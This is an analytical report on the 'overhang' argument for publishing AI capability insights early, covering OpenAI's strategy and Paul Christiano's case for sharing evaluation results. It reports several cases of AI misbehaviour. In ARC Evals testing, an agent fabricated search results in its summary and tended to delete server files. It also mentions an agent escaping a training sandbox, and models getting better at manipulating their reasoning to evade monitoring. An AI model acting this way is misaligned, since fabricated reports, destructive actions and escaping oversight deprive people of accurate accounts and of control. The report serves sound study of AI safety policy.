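# The Overhang Argument for Publishing AI Capability Insights Early

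## What the overhang argument claims

According to the overhang argument, people who discover how to make AI systems more capable should use or publish that knowledge early. If they wait, computing power and unused ideas pile up, and AI later improves in a sudden jump that is harder to handle than steady progress.

The overhang is the amount by which capability could rise quickly because something needed for it already exists but nobody uses it yet. In this report, a capability insight is knowledge such as a training method, a design for an AI agent or a formula for predicting how well a larger model will do. The argument is unusual because people make it on grounds of safety. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, offered a version of it in 2023, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano put rough numbers on parts of it the same year.

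### Compute, scaling laws and takeoff

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train or run AI systems. They measure it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. In a training run, a developer feeds a model a very large amount of text or other data while an algorithm gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts the data well. The largest training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months, while running a single copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips.

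A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that relates the resources put into a model to how well it predicts text it has not seen. The usual measure of error is log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. In a simple form, the loss L falls with compute C as L = E + a·C^(−b), where E is the error that more compute cannot remove and a and b are fitted constants. If b were 0.05, ten times the compute would cut the removable part of the error by about 11 percent. A laboratory can use the formula to estimate what a bigger run will achieve before paying for it, so a scaling law is a capability insight even though it contains no new technique.

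Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by how efficiently current methods use it, so it grows when either hardware or techniques improve. A laboratory that doubles its chips and also finds a method that gets the same result from half the computation has quadrupled its effective compute.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years and fast if it lasts minutes to days, according to *Superintelligence 6*, a chapter summary for an online reading group. Bostrom modelled the speed of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. An overhang lowers that difficulty. If a lot of suitable hardware is for sale, a project can grow by orders of magnitude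 just by buying it.

### The argument in four steps

Its defenders differ in emphasis, but the argument needs four claims.

1. Compute and the other inputs to AI keep growing whether or not anyone knows a given insight.
2. Somebody will find the insight anyway, whatever its first discoverer does with it.
3. The later the insight comes into use, the larger the jump in capability when it does.
4. A late jump is worse than earlier, gradual progress, even after counting the time lost by moving early.

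Without step 1, no inputs accumulate. Chip-making and investment clearly continue while one insight is withheld, but they also depend partly on AI progress. *Cruxes for overhang*, a post by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes several feedback loops in which better systems earn revenue, attract investors and recruits, and help with research. Withholding an insight may therefore also slow the growth of the inputs, so that less accumulates.

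Step 2 can support either publishing or staying silent, depending on when others would find the idea. If rivals will find it next month, publishing today averts almost no jump, because almost nothing can build up in a month. If they would need ten years, publishing may avert a large jump, but it also gives up as much as ten years the world could have used to prepare. If nobody else would ever find the idea, staying silent prevents the jump altogether.

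For step 3, AI Impacts offers two simplified pictures of what happens when a leading laboratory stops enlarging its training runs and later resumes. In the first, capability follows an underlying curve, and the laboratory catches up with the curve as soon as it can. In the second, progress resumes at its old rate, so a two-year pause delays all later progress by two years. If capability normally rises by one unit a year, then in the third year, after a two-year pause, it rises by three units in the first picture and one in the second. AI Impacts expects the actual result to fall between the two but does not say where. One reason to doubt full catch-up is that developers learn from each run, so a team would do better with a training run of 10^28 FLOP if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier.

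Step 4 is a comparison, and a person could accept the earlier steps and still reject it. AI Impacts frames the choice as two years of steady progress or two years of no progress followed by the same total gain all at once. Both paths reach the same capability on the same date, but the gradual one gives safety researchers stronger models to study along the way and gives governments and the public time to adjust to each level. Publishing early may not offer that choice, because it may also make dangerous systems arrive sooner. If it does, the benefit of smoother progress has to outweigh the loss of time before they arrive.

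Even if all four steps are true, they imply only that an insight should be used early, which a laboratory could do privately. The argument for publishing also requires that outsiders need the knowledge, either to use it or to anticipate future developments.

### Compute overhang and method overhang

A compute overhang is computing power that people could put to a new use at once. Suppose that a program as able as a human engineer needs 1,000 chips to run. A laboratory with 2,000 chips when it writes the program can run two copies. If its stock of chips doubles every two years and it writes the program ten years later instead, it will have 64,000 chips and can run 64 copies on the first day.

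A reader commenting under the AI Impacts post estimated that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, probably took about 10,000 graphics processors to train and could run on about eight. At that ratio, the processors that trained GPT-4 could then run more than a thousand copies of it.

A method overhang consists of ideas or techniques that would immediately raise capability but remain undiscovered, secret or neglected. For example, a programmer might write a short piece of software that lets a language model that answers one question at a time run code, read the error messages and try again. The same model on the same chips can then finish jobs it couldn't before. Until somebody wrote that software, the difference in capability was a method overhang. Gains from such techniques multiply, so three withheld techniques that each halve the computation needed for a given result would raise effective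 compute eightfold if they all came into use in the same month.

The two kinds often occur together, because putting idle compute to use takes a new method. But they need separate evidence, because undiscovered ideas can't be counted the way chips can, and an idea that one laboratory keeps secret may still reach the others in pieces. In a post about limits on training compute, AI Impacts says that overhang clearly does not apply to policies that merely slow the spread of ideas. If that is right, much of the case for publishing methods fails at step 3, even if caps on training compute do lead to a later jump in capabilities.

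By 2026 "overhang" had acquired another meaning. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) used "capability overhang" for the gap between what AI systems can do and the value that most people, businesses and countries get from them. Three days later, OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang*, a report on how typical users lag behind the tools. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, warned that a few countries would pull ahead economically. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote that the phrase kept coming up at that month's Davos meeting and that the company's "frontier users" draw on seven times as much intelligence as the average user (Fortune, 2026). The overhang argument does not concern this gap, which people close by learning to use models they already have.

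### Four ways of revealing what works

"Revealing what works" can mean publishing a method, publishing a measurement of capability, showing that something is possible, or releasing a product. These reach different audiences, who learn different things from them.

A paper or code release that explains a method mostly informs other developers. They can copy the method fairly easily, because one group's use of an algorithm doesn't prevent another's. Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, expected this to make the race closer, because once everyone has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate the leader from the rest. A leader with rivals close behind would then find it hard to stop to work on safety. Copying still takes time and effort, so the originator keeps some head start. Legislators and the public learn rather little from such releases, and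 Bostrom thought that openness about technical details might do less for general foresight than openness about capabilities and plans.

A measurement shows what a system can do, such as complete half of a set of tasks that each take a skilled person a day. Governments, employers and safety researchers can use it to see how far AI has come and plan accordingly. Bostrom noted that a government could also see when it would have to step in to keep control of the technology, and he thought this would make nationalization more likely. Competitors learn how far ahead or behind they are, which makes the race worse in some models of AI competition, but they don't learn how to catch up. Scaling laws are harder to classify, because they are measurements that also show developers how to allocate compute.

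A laboratory can also demonstrate a result without revealing how it got it. Rivals then learn that the search can succeed, which may be enough for them to fund their own. Bostrom mentions in passing that a firm can profit just from being the first to know that an important technology has become feasible, which suggests that this knowledge is valuable even without the method. Outsiders may learn something too, and AI Impacts thinks frightening demonstrations could help prepare society.

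Releasing a product lets customers find out what the system is good for and where it fails, and lets the developer find out what customers do with it. Rivals can study the system's behaviour even if its design stays secret. It seems to AI Impacts that society's preparation depends largely on this kind of wide deployment, whereas safety researchers could get most of what they need if laboratories shared models with them privately. Product revenue also pays for more compute.

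A laboratory reduces an overhang directly when it publishes a method or sells a product, because others can start using the method and the product uses compute that might have stood idle. Publishing a measurement doesn't put idle chips to use or reveal secret techniques, so its benefit depends on what people do after reading it.

### Early uses of the term

The idea is older than language models. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg examined a popular forecast that cheap computer hardware would soon match the human brain, and that the software for human-level AI would follow within a couple of decades, before 2060. Critics doubted that good hardware would lead to good software. Shulman and Sandberg asked what it would mean if the critics were right.

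Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarized their answer after a conference talk. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will strain the largest computers its builders can afford. Those computers will have little capacity left for extra copies, and further growth must wait for more hardware. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will keep improving past "human equivalence" while researchers search for the missing ideas. Whoever finds them will have a "hardware overhang" and can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions. Pessimists about software should therefore expect AI to come late and very suddenly. Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a "late but smooth singularity".

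Others soon took up the idea. *Future technology merger or trainwreck* (2011), a blog post, quotes a speaker called Jaan, probably Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, who warned that each year without the right algorithm would add to the spare computing power the first AI started with. *Computing Overhang*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, dates back to at least 2012 and cites a chapter from that year, *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. The entry describes a situation in which new algorithms can use existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its editors thought this plausible because evolution had produced the brain without foresight, so the brain's algorithms were unlikely to be the most efficient possible.

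Bostrom's 2014 book extended the argument from hardware to "content", since a machine that had just learned to read well might quickly absorb the whole internet. A participant in the reading group objected that a project would surely have used cheap hardware and free text before it reached human level. By 2018 the hardware sense was settled enough for AI Impacts to publish a reference entry, *Hardware overhang*, which contrasts a hardware overhang with the case in which the software comes first and powerful AI is at first expensive and rare.

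All these texts describe the overhang as a danger, a reason to expect a fast takeoff with little warning. None of them presents it as a reason to publish, though Sandberg came closest. He wrote that if a late, sharp transition looked likely, people should either try to remove the software limits early, which he presumed would be very hard, or speed up another route, such as emulating human brains. He also considered slowing hardware growth, and asked who would want to do that.

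Some drew the opposite lesson about openness. Bostrom (2017) considers a world with a hardware overhang in which one last algorithmic idea sets off an intelligence explosion. If everyone shares their ideas, a small group needs to add only the final one, so openness makes it more likely that such a group gains control of the future. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, raised a similar worry in a passage reproduced by Willison (2024). He argued that if takeoff is fast and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, releasing everything helps an unscrupulous actor with an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI.

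## OpenAI's case for moving early

Sam Altman made OpenAI's case for building advanced AI soon in *Planning for AGI and Beyond*, an essay OpenAI published in February 2023, three months after it released ChatGPT. He defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. He thought society could not stop AGI's development forever and should not want to, so the remaining question was how AGI should arrive.

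### The safest quadrant

Altman sorted possible futures by whether the first AGI arrives soon or late (short or long timelines) and whether more powerful successors follow slowly or quickly (slow or fast takeoff). He wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the "safest quadrant" of the four was short timelines with a slow takeoff.

OpenAI wanted a slow takeoff because it would leave more time for safety research and for adapting. It also wanted short timelines, which is odder because an early AGI leaves less time to prepare. All else equal, someone who cared only about safety would probably choose a late AGI followed by a slow takeoff. Altman preferred an early date because he thought it would make coordination easier and, by reducing compute overhang, make a slow takeoff more likely.

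Altman did not explain the point about coordination, but *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote three months later with OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggests what he may have had in mind. They wrote that the cost of building superintelligence, meaning systems dramatically more capable than AGI, fell every year and that the number of groups trying was rising rapidly. If so, each year of delay adds parties to any future agreement, and five laboratories can make and enforce a deal more easily than fifty. They also thought that stopping the technology would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. But short timelines also leave governments fewer years to negotiate and to build an inspectorate, and Altman did not weigh this drawback.

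To illustrate the compute reason, suppose the first AGI needs a training run that would cost $10 billion today, and the price of computation halves every two years. If everyone stopped large-scale work for ten years, the same run would then cost about $310 million. Many more companies and governments could afford it, and a developer who still had $10 billion could immediately do a run 32 times as large. In this example, the delay makes takeoff faster and coordination harder, so Altman's two reasons reinforce each other.

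But the example assumes that a long timeline means a halt. Timelines can also be long because AGI is difficult, and developers might train the largest models they can afford every year and still need another decade. They would have used each generation of chips as it came out, so nobody could suddenly do a run 32 times larger for the same money. An early AGI can also arrive with a big compute overhang if its developer has spent only a small part of what investors would fund. So short timelines reduce the overhang compared with a long halt followed by a restart, but may not reduce it compared with slower, continuous work. The reasoning also takes the growth of chip supply as given, which is in tension with Altman's later plans to expand chip production.

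Altman expected takeoff to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI could speed up its own development, even if an early start made takeoff slow at first.

### What iterative deployment is meant to teach

OpenAI releases a series of gradually stronger systems so that the company and society can learn from each one, an approach it calls iterative deployment. Altman argued that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan without learning from real use. OpenAI hoped that deploying weaker systems first would help avoid situations in which people have only one chance to get things right.

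Early deployment is supposed to teach developers how systems fail. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from early 2025, attributes the company's policy of iterative deployment to a change of view. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump from systems that solved toy problems to ones that changed the world. On that view, today's systems are mainly useful for practising extreme caution. The company now expects a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which developers make the next one safe by studying the current one. Iterative deployment therefore works only as long as lessons from each system apply to the next, and there is less reason to expect that when the step between them is larger.

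OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how a small group inside the company used a model trained for long-running tasks, and it failed in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is decent evidence that use exposes problems that testing misses. But OpenAI's own staff found these problems without any public release, so it supports trying models out in stages more than it supports selling them early.

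Altman also believed that safety research needs strong models to work on. He wrote that OpenAI's best safety work had come from its most capable models, though he added that safety should progress faster relative to capability than it had. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave two examples in *An Alien Mind* (2026). One is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of a model's answers to steer its training. The other is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which developers read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. This monitoring was impossible before models reasoned in writing. Someone has to build a stronger model to make this kind of research possible, but they don't have to sell it.

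Public release matters more for what everyone else learns. Altman wanted people and institutions to experience AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves, adapt the economy and put regulation in place while the stakes were relatively low. In an interview after ChatGPT's release, he called very gradual release the most responsible way to introduce the technology (*Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*). He later told the venture capital firm a16z that people had dismissed or ignored AGI for years, then suddenly cared after ChatGPT. "You can't just drop the thing at the end," he said. Private testing probably could not have made the public care in the same way.

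However, this argument supports small steps, which do not have to begin early. Five models released six months apart give the public five rounds of experience whether the series starts in 2023 or 2028. The start date matters because of the overhang. If chips have piled up by 2028, the first model in the series could be far stronger than anything people have seen. A developer could avoid that by training a small model first and then larger ones, but rivals with the same chips might not wait. The case for starting early therefore depends partly on expecting that developers won't hold back when they can go faster.

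### The premise that publishing methods requires

Altman's essay supports releasing products more than any other way of revealing what works. It also gives some support to publishing measurements, because he thought it important to share information about progress with the public and wanted major governments to have insight into training runs above a certain scale. But a product launch also shows rivals what works, and Altman listed the acceleration of an unsafe race among the possible harms of deployment.

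He did not extend the argument to methods. In the same essay he wrote that OpenAI had originally been wrong about openness and no longer planned to release everything, although it would still open-source some things. It now wanted to find safe ways to share access to its systems and their benefits.

The case for building early supports publishing methods only if we also assume that when one laboratory keeps an insight to itself, others will find it later with more compute, and that the resulting jump in capabilities will do more harm than the extra speed and competition publication would have caused.

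That premise is doubtful when the laboratory already uses the insight in its products. Suppose a company doubles its effective compute by finding a method that halves the computation needed for a given result, and then releases a stronger model. A year later, a rival with a similar stock of chips finds the same method and catches up. The rival has made a jump, but to a level that customers, regulators and safety researchers have known for a year. The jump would reach capabilities the world had not seen if the rival had far more compute than the discoverer, or if the discoverer had never used the method. Sutskever's early worry about an unscrupulous actor with vast hardware concerned the first case.

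Altman also favoured wide access because he expected it to produce more and better research, decentralize power and bring in ideas from more people. Those benefits could justify open methods, but they have nothing to do with avoiding a jump in capabilities.

### OpenAI's publication record

OpenAI published less about its methods as more people came to use its products. In 2019 it initially withheld its language model GPT-2, citing possible malicious use, then released successively larger versions over the year. In 2020 its researchers published a paper on scaling laws for language models and another describing GPT-3's size, design and training data. The GPT-4 technical report came out in March 2023, a few weeks after Altman's essay. It included many test results but left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons.

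Insiders disagree about what the GPT-2 episode meant. In its 2025 post, OpenAI attributed its initial refusal to release the model to its earlier expectation of a sudden break. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, the company's former head of policy research, praised most of the post but accused OpenAI of rewriting the "history of GPT-2 in a concerning way". OpenAI released the model in stages over nine months, which does look a lot like iterative deployment. Altman (2026) came closer to that reading in *Our principles*. He called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect, but said it had led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment, "one of the most important things we've figured out". The disagreement affects whether caution about release counts as part of the iterative deployment policy or as a mistake that the policy replaced.

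The history of OpenAI's reasoning models is more awkward for anyone who thinks capability insights should come out early. Pachocki recalled that in mid-2023, a project called RLSlow gave his team confidence that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. He and a colleague stayed at the office that night, wondering how to alert people to what this meant. The public first got access to such a model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Some of that time must have gone to development, but for more than a year a major insight was known mainly inside OpenAI.

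When OpenAI released o1-preview, it hid the model's chain of thought from users. Pachocki says developers can trust this written reasoning more if they never reward or punish its content, because the model then gains no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. He says OpenAI hid the reasoning mainly to avoid pressure to supervise it, and secondarily to prevent distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's output. He gave this account two years after the decision, and he has a stake in it. If the account is accurate, OpenAI had a safety reason for secrecy that the overhang argument does not address, because using idle chips does not make a model's reasoning more trustworthy.

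### Calls for limits in 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety requirements, which he wanted auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce. He wrote in *An Alien Mind* that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Alignment here means getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards.

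He worried most that the tools for checking models were becoming less effective just as AI began to drive its own development. Models had become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they could do more without writing that reasoning down. He expected further capability jumps at least as large as those of the previous three years. He also strongly expected that progress could continue into recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors.

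The strongest reason Pachocki still saw for training much smarter models quickly was to build defences against other AI, for instance by securing critical computer systems before attackers reach them. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, called this circular, since it answers the dangers of powerful AI with more powerful AI, and thought it was in tension with the call to slow down. The two can be compatible if developers use today's models for defence while holding back the next generation, but only as long as nobody else builds a stronger attacker. Pachocki never mentions an overhang, though an essay on whether to slow down would have been a natural place to discuss it.

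Altman called the essay important, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Later that month, he said in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) that OpenAI should not train or deploy models without a credible case that people could control and monitor them. On November 30, he and Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they still thought it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

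*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarized a plan in which laboratories would agree on a series of capability thresholds and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and human abilities grew. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, for which it had just published its scores. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They wanted shared rules so that cautious laboratories would not fall behind. They said OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, had come "at a real competitive cost".

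Altman told a podcast the following week that he was a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and found the conclusion hard to accept. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) quotes him as saying that he was not very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people. Although he had made iterative deployment OpenAI's policy, limiting the speed and extent of self-improvement seemed more important to him than ensuring that everybody can use new models before laboratories use them for automated research.

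### A reversal or a later stage

There is good textual evidence that Altman was carrying out the 2023 plan. He had already written in that year's essay that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. He expected that AGI projects would need to coordinate to slow down "at critical junctures", and he suggested that the most advanced ones might agree to limit the growth of the compute they used for new models. Three months later he, Brockman and Sutskever raised the idea of capping the annual growth of frontier capability. On this reading, OpenAI moved fast while systems were weak so that it could slow down once they became dangerous, as they now had.

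The overhang reasoning is harder to carry over. If a long delay lets compute pile up and then causes a jump, a capability limit should do the same while it lasts. How serious this is depends on how long the limit lasts. Suppose effective compute grows fourfold a year and a developer freezes its models while everything else continues. Ending the freeze after two weeks would let the developer increase its effective compute by about 5 percent, after six months double it, and after ten years multiply it by about a million. Someone who feared the ten-year halt in 2023 can consistently accept a short pause in 2026. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, announced on November 30 that his company would delay its next large training run by at least six weeks. At the same assumed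 growth rate, a six-week delay would allow a jump of about 17 percent.

Under thresholds without an end date, a laboratory might wait years before it could show adequate safeguards, while its data centres kept growing. When OpenAI moved its Astra models into more secure environments in August 2026, their share of its graphics processors fell by 59 percent within a week, and increased use by other models made up for about 85 percent of the drop, according to company records reported by The Next Web. OpenAI could presumably move those processors back just as quickly, so they are a compute overhang even while other models use them. To keep its 2026 limits consistent with its 2023 argument, OpenAI would have to limit compute as well, or let capability rise in small steps once each threshold opens.

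The forecast behind the safest quadrant has also had mixed results. Timelines turned out short, but Pachocki expects jumps as big as the last ones or bigger, and in late 2026 OpenAI was still asking its competitors for the coordination that short timelines were supposed to make easier. Altman could still be right, because a later AGI might have brought a faster takeoff and even less agreement. But the world could end up with short timelines and a fast takeoff, the combination that leaves the least time before and after AGI arrives.

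## Paul Christiano's case for sharing information about capabilities

In July 2023, Paul Christiano argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that people who test AI systems should publish what they learn, even if it might also help others build stronger ones (Christiano, 2023). He was addressing a narrower question than Altman, who asked when the world should build AGI. Christiano believed that sharing this information significantly reduces the risk from powerful AI, even if it attracts more investment. He gave numerical estimates for the main steps of his argument so readers can see which estimates his conclusion depends on, though he called one of them a wild guess.

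### What he wanted to share

Christiano ran the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, and advised its testing project, ARC Evals. Beth Barnes led the project, which later became an independent organization called METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research).

Barnes's team wanted to know whether a model could copy itself to new servers, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. A language model alone only produces text, so the team had to write software that turned it into a language-model agent, a model set up to pursue a task over many steps, usually with tools. In a 2023 talk, Barnes described an agent that could run commands on a server, hand subtasks to new copies of itself and write down its reasoning. The team asked it to improve its own software. The agent, which used an OpenAI model called text-davinci-003, sensibly divided up the task and searched the right file. When the search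 found nothing, it made up results and reported them in a summary. Barnes said the model also tended to delete all the files on the server.

Testers have to study failures like these to find out how far a model is from being dangerous, and they may fix a few to see whether the agent then succeeds. A company that sells agents could use their notes as a list of problems to fix.

Christiano wanted testers to share their tasks and testing software, the results for particular agents, and discussions of what the agents did well and badly. He also included small improvements in agent design when these were hard to separate from the results. His list didn't cover methods for training the underlying language models.

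ARC Evals was more cautious. Its August 2023 report on agents built from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude left out full transcripts and detailed accounts of the agents' strengths and weaknesses. ARC Evals' *Managing risks of our own work* gave the team's best guess that a fuller report would have reduced risk, but some reviewers of a draft had significant concerns. The project also appointed an outside committee that could publicly criticize its decisions. The announcement, *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, acknowledged that publishing ARC Evals' full methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. Christiano thought the team should eventually share considerably more. In March 2024, Barnes and her colleague Megan Kinniment announced a public set of resources for testing how well models act on their own.

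At least one real case supports the worry about leaks. In 2023 a programmer, Toran Bruce Richards, released Auto-GPT, a popular program that let a language model pursue goals on its own. He told ARC Evals that he was inspired by a description of its tests in a document OpenAI had published about GPT-4. ARC Evals thought that someone would probably have built a similar program soon anyway, because the developers of another toolkit, LangChain, had independently started earlier. The episode shows that even a short description of a test can give away a method. It is weaker evidence that such leaks cause harm, since Christiano and one of his main critics both thought that Auto-GPT didn't really work.

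### Neglected agent design as "dry tinder"

Christiano's first argument is about a method overhang. In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were spending only millions on agent design, and agent design mattered a lot, then a little extra money could raise capability a great deal. He called this "dry tinder". As agents became more profitable, companies would invest much more in them and quickly find the easy improvements. If someone finds those improvements earlier, fewer will be left, and progress will be slower later, when AI is more powerful.

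Christiano called the time returned in this way "clawback". He said that, if he had to guess, speeding up AI by one day through better agents would later give back half a day.

Suppose that dangerous AI would otherwise arrive in ten years, and that better agent designs immediately move the field forward by one year. If slower progress later offsets half of that gain, dangerous AI arrives in nine and a half years. The world loses a year with weak AI and gains half a year with strong AI, which balances out if time with strong AI is worth twice as much as time with weak AI.

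If each day of speed-up now gives back r days later, and each later day is worth v days now, the net value of a one-day speed-up is r·v − 1. Christiano guessed that r was 0.5 and that v was about 2 for technical safety work, because researchers would by then be studying real failures in systems much like the ones they feared. These guesses give a net value of zero. He was sympathetic to values of r from 0 to 0.9, which, with v at 2, give anything from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days. So we can't determine from the first argument alone whether a speed-up is good or bad.

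The result depends just as much on v, which Christiano thought could be much higher than 2. He believed one extra day for AI policy in 2023 was far better than two extra days a few years earlier, and he expected several more doublings. Two more doublings would raise v to 4, and the same r of 0.5 would then give a net gain of one day. A speed-up gives a net gain whenever r is greater than 1/v. Christiano thought simple models and the previous ten years of AI both supported some clawback, but his figures for r and v were personal estimates.

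Christiano would have felt even more strongly if good agent design could make existing models transformative. In that case, he thought, it would be by far most important to notice the overhang, slow progress beyond GPT-4, and get useful work out of models that were still fairly safe. His argument for using neglected methods is therefore compatible with slowing the training of bigger models.

### Which kinds of progress give time back

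In a footnote, Christiano pointed out that r can be negative and that its average over all forms of AI progress is zero. If everything that contributes to AI, including chips, data, funding and research, moved forward by one day, dangerous AI would arrive exactly one day sooner, and no time would come back. So if some kinds of progress do give time back, others must take extra time away.

He expected r to be positive in areas that receive little investment, because they can expand easily later, and negative in areas that already receive a lot. He guessed that it was above zero for all software progress and AI-specific investment, and well below zero for improvements in the amount and quality of compute. One likely reason for the difference is that chip factories take years to build, so a country that starts late can't catch up quickly by spending more, whereas a programmer might write missing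 agent software in weeks. If r is −0.5 for chip-making, a one-day advance brings dangerous AI a day and a half closer, and with v at 2 the net value is −2 days.

Christiano noted that if laboratories bought every available graphics processor in 2023, they could train bigger models the next year. After that, they would have to wait for the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make more chips, and then for new factories. He therefore thought the overhang argument applied to some extent to most AI investment at the time, but he considered it more important for agents than for hardware or more efficient language models.

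Because r averages zero, nobody can use clawback to defend faster AI progress in general. Anyone using it has to show that their contribution is in a neglected area. Agent design may have been neglected in 2023, but by late 2026 the major developers were all selling agents. By Christiano's reasoning, r for agent design has probably fallen.

In 2023, Christiano tentatively guessed that better agent design was good on balance, mainly because he thought agents were a relatively safe kind of AI. Even so, he was hesitant to accelerate agents to improve safety and strongly discouraged others from trying. He thought a safety researcher would add little because capabilities researchers were already looking for the same improvements. He also thought successful agents would attract money to the rest of AI, which would leave less time to react. He accepted some acceleration as a side effect of publishing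 useful information but did not aim for it.

### GPT-4 in 2012

Christiano was more confident that faster progress would have been good in the past. He imagined that humanity had trained GPT-4 in 2012 for $250 million, with a larger research community and more computers, though worse ones. He thought this would have made the world safer. Developers would already have been spending heavily, so going further would have been prohibitively expensive, and regulators would have found progress easier to control. AI would also have been using a much larger share of the world's computers, leaving less spare hardware for extra copies, so an intelligence explosion might have been several times slower.

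Christiano didn't think that the world's preparation from 2012 to 2022 made up for the lost safety benefits.

He had made a similar point earlier in 2023, in reply to *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a critical post by Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment. He wrote that if researchers had built GPT-3 in 2010, the world might have reached the capabilities of 2023 by 2018 and then progressed more slowly. He guessed that faster progress was good until around the time of GPT-3, in 2020, and bad after that. By 2023 society was investing much more in understanding and adapting to AI, and companies were on course to scale up by another five orders of magnitude "distressingly quickly".

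The formula helps explain why his answer changed. If a day in 2012 was worth a tenth as much as a day close to dangerous AI, then v was 10, and an r of just over 0.1 was enough to justify a speed-up. Once dangerous AI is close, a day now is worth about as much as a day later, so v is about 1 and a speed-up is harmful for any r below 1. Someone can therefore accept Christiano's whole argument for 2012 and reject it for 2026 if they think the valuable late period has begun.

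### The value of public understanding

Christiano's second argument would hold even if slower progress later never made up for the time lost by publishing early. He thought that a broad understanding of what AI can do, and how that is likely to change, would greatly reduce the risk.

Sharing information about capabilities would help partly by informing developers, who are less likely to spend enough on precautions if they underestimate their systems. For example, how well a laboratory should protect a model from theft depends on how much damage the stolen model could do. Even a careful laboratory can fail if it wrongly believes that its model can't tell a test from real use, or can't find a way around human control. Governments also react to dangerous capabilities, but without a dramatic accident, they need someone to tell them which ones exist. Christiano added that clear public evidence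 makes reckless policies harder to defend.

Christiano believed that realistic improvements in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent. His "wild guess" was that the benefits of sharing capability information were 5 to 10 times as large as the harm from acceleration. For example, if the chance of a catastrophe were 20 percent and better understanding reduced it by a fifth, or four percentage points, his ratio would imply that acceleration added back 0.4 to 0.8 points.

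Christiano had several reasons to expect that sharing information about capabilities would do little harm. The people pushing hardest for progress were already running short of chips, money and trained researchers, so extra enthusiasm would have less and less effect. They also knew their models well, so published test results would mostly inform outsiders. And progress depended on so many things that better information about capabilities was unlikely to change its speed much.

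Christiano also doubted that ideas stay secret for long. Several people independently discovered chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to reason step by step, within two months of GPT-3's release. OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. He thought the technique spread slowly because few people had access to GPT-3 and because it didn't yet work very well. If so, publishing such an idea does little harm but also removes little overhang.

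This second argument is more convincing than the first, although Christiano never derived the ratio of 5 to 10. His point about who learns from test results is plausible, and it explains why the benefits could be large even if the effect on speed is small. But outsiders don't always respond to news of a capability by becoming more careful. Richards, who did not work at a leading laboratory, used what he learned to build an agent, Auto-GPT.

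One reader of the post worried that laboratories would compete for the best score on ARC Evals' tests. A team member replied that ARC Evals had published only how many agents completed each task, which makes it harder to compare models. Another reader thought the most important question was what people would try anyway. To this reader, a controlled test of a dangerous kind of agent seemed clearly good if somebody was about to release one, but building a better version much earlier did not. A third pointed out that secrecy can also leave safety researchers behind. Agents like Auto-GPT had surprised many of them, while capabilities researchers discussed their ideas freely. This reader still mostly favoured keeping existing secrecy policies for now.

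Christiano said in the comments that either argument would be enough to justify sharing. Someone could support sharing because they like the spread of capability information in general, or because they like certain improvements to agents. He also thought he should probably have put the second argument first.

### An earlier defence of RLHF

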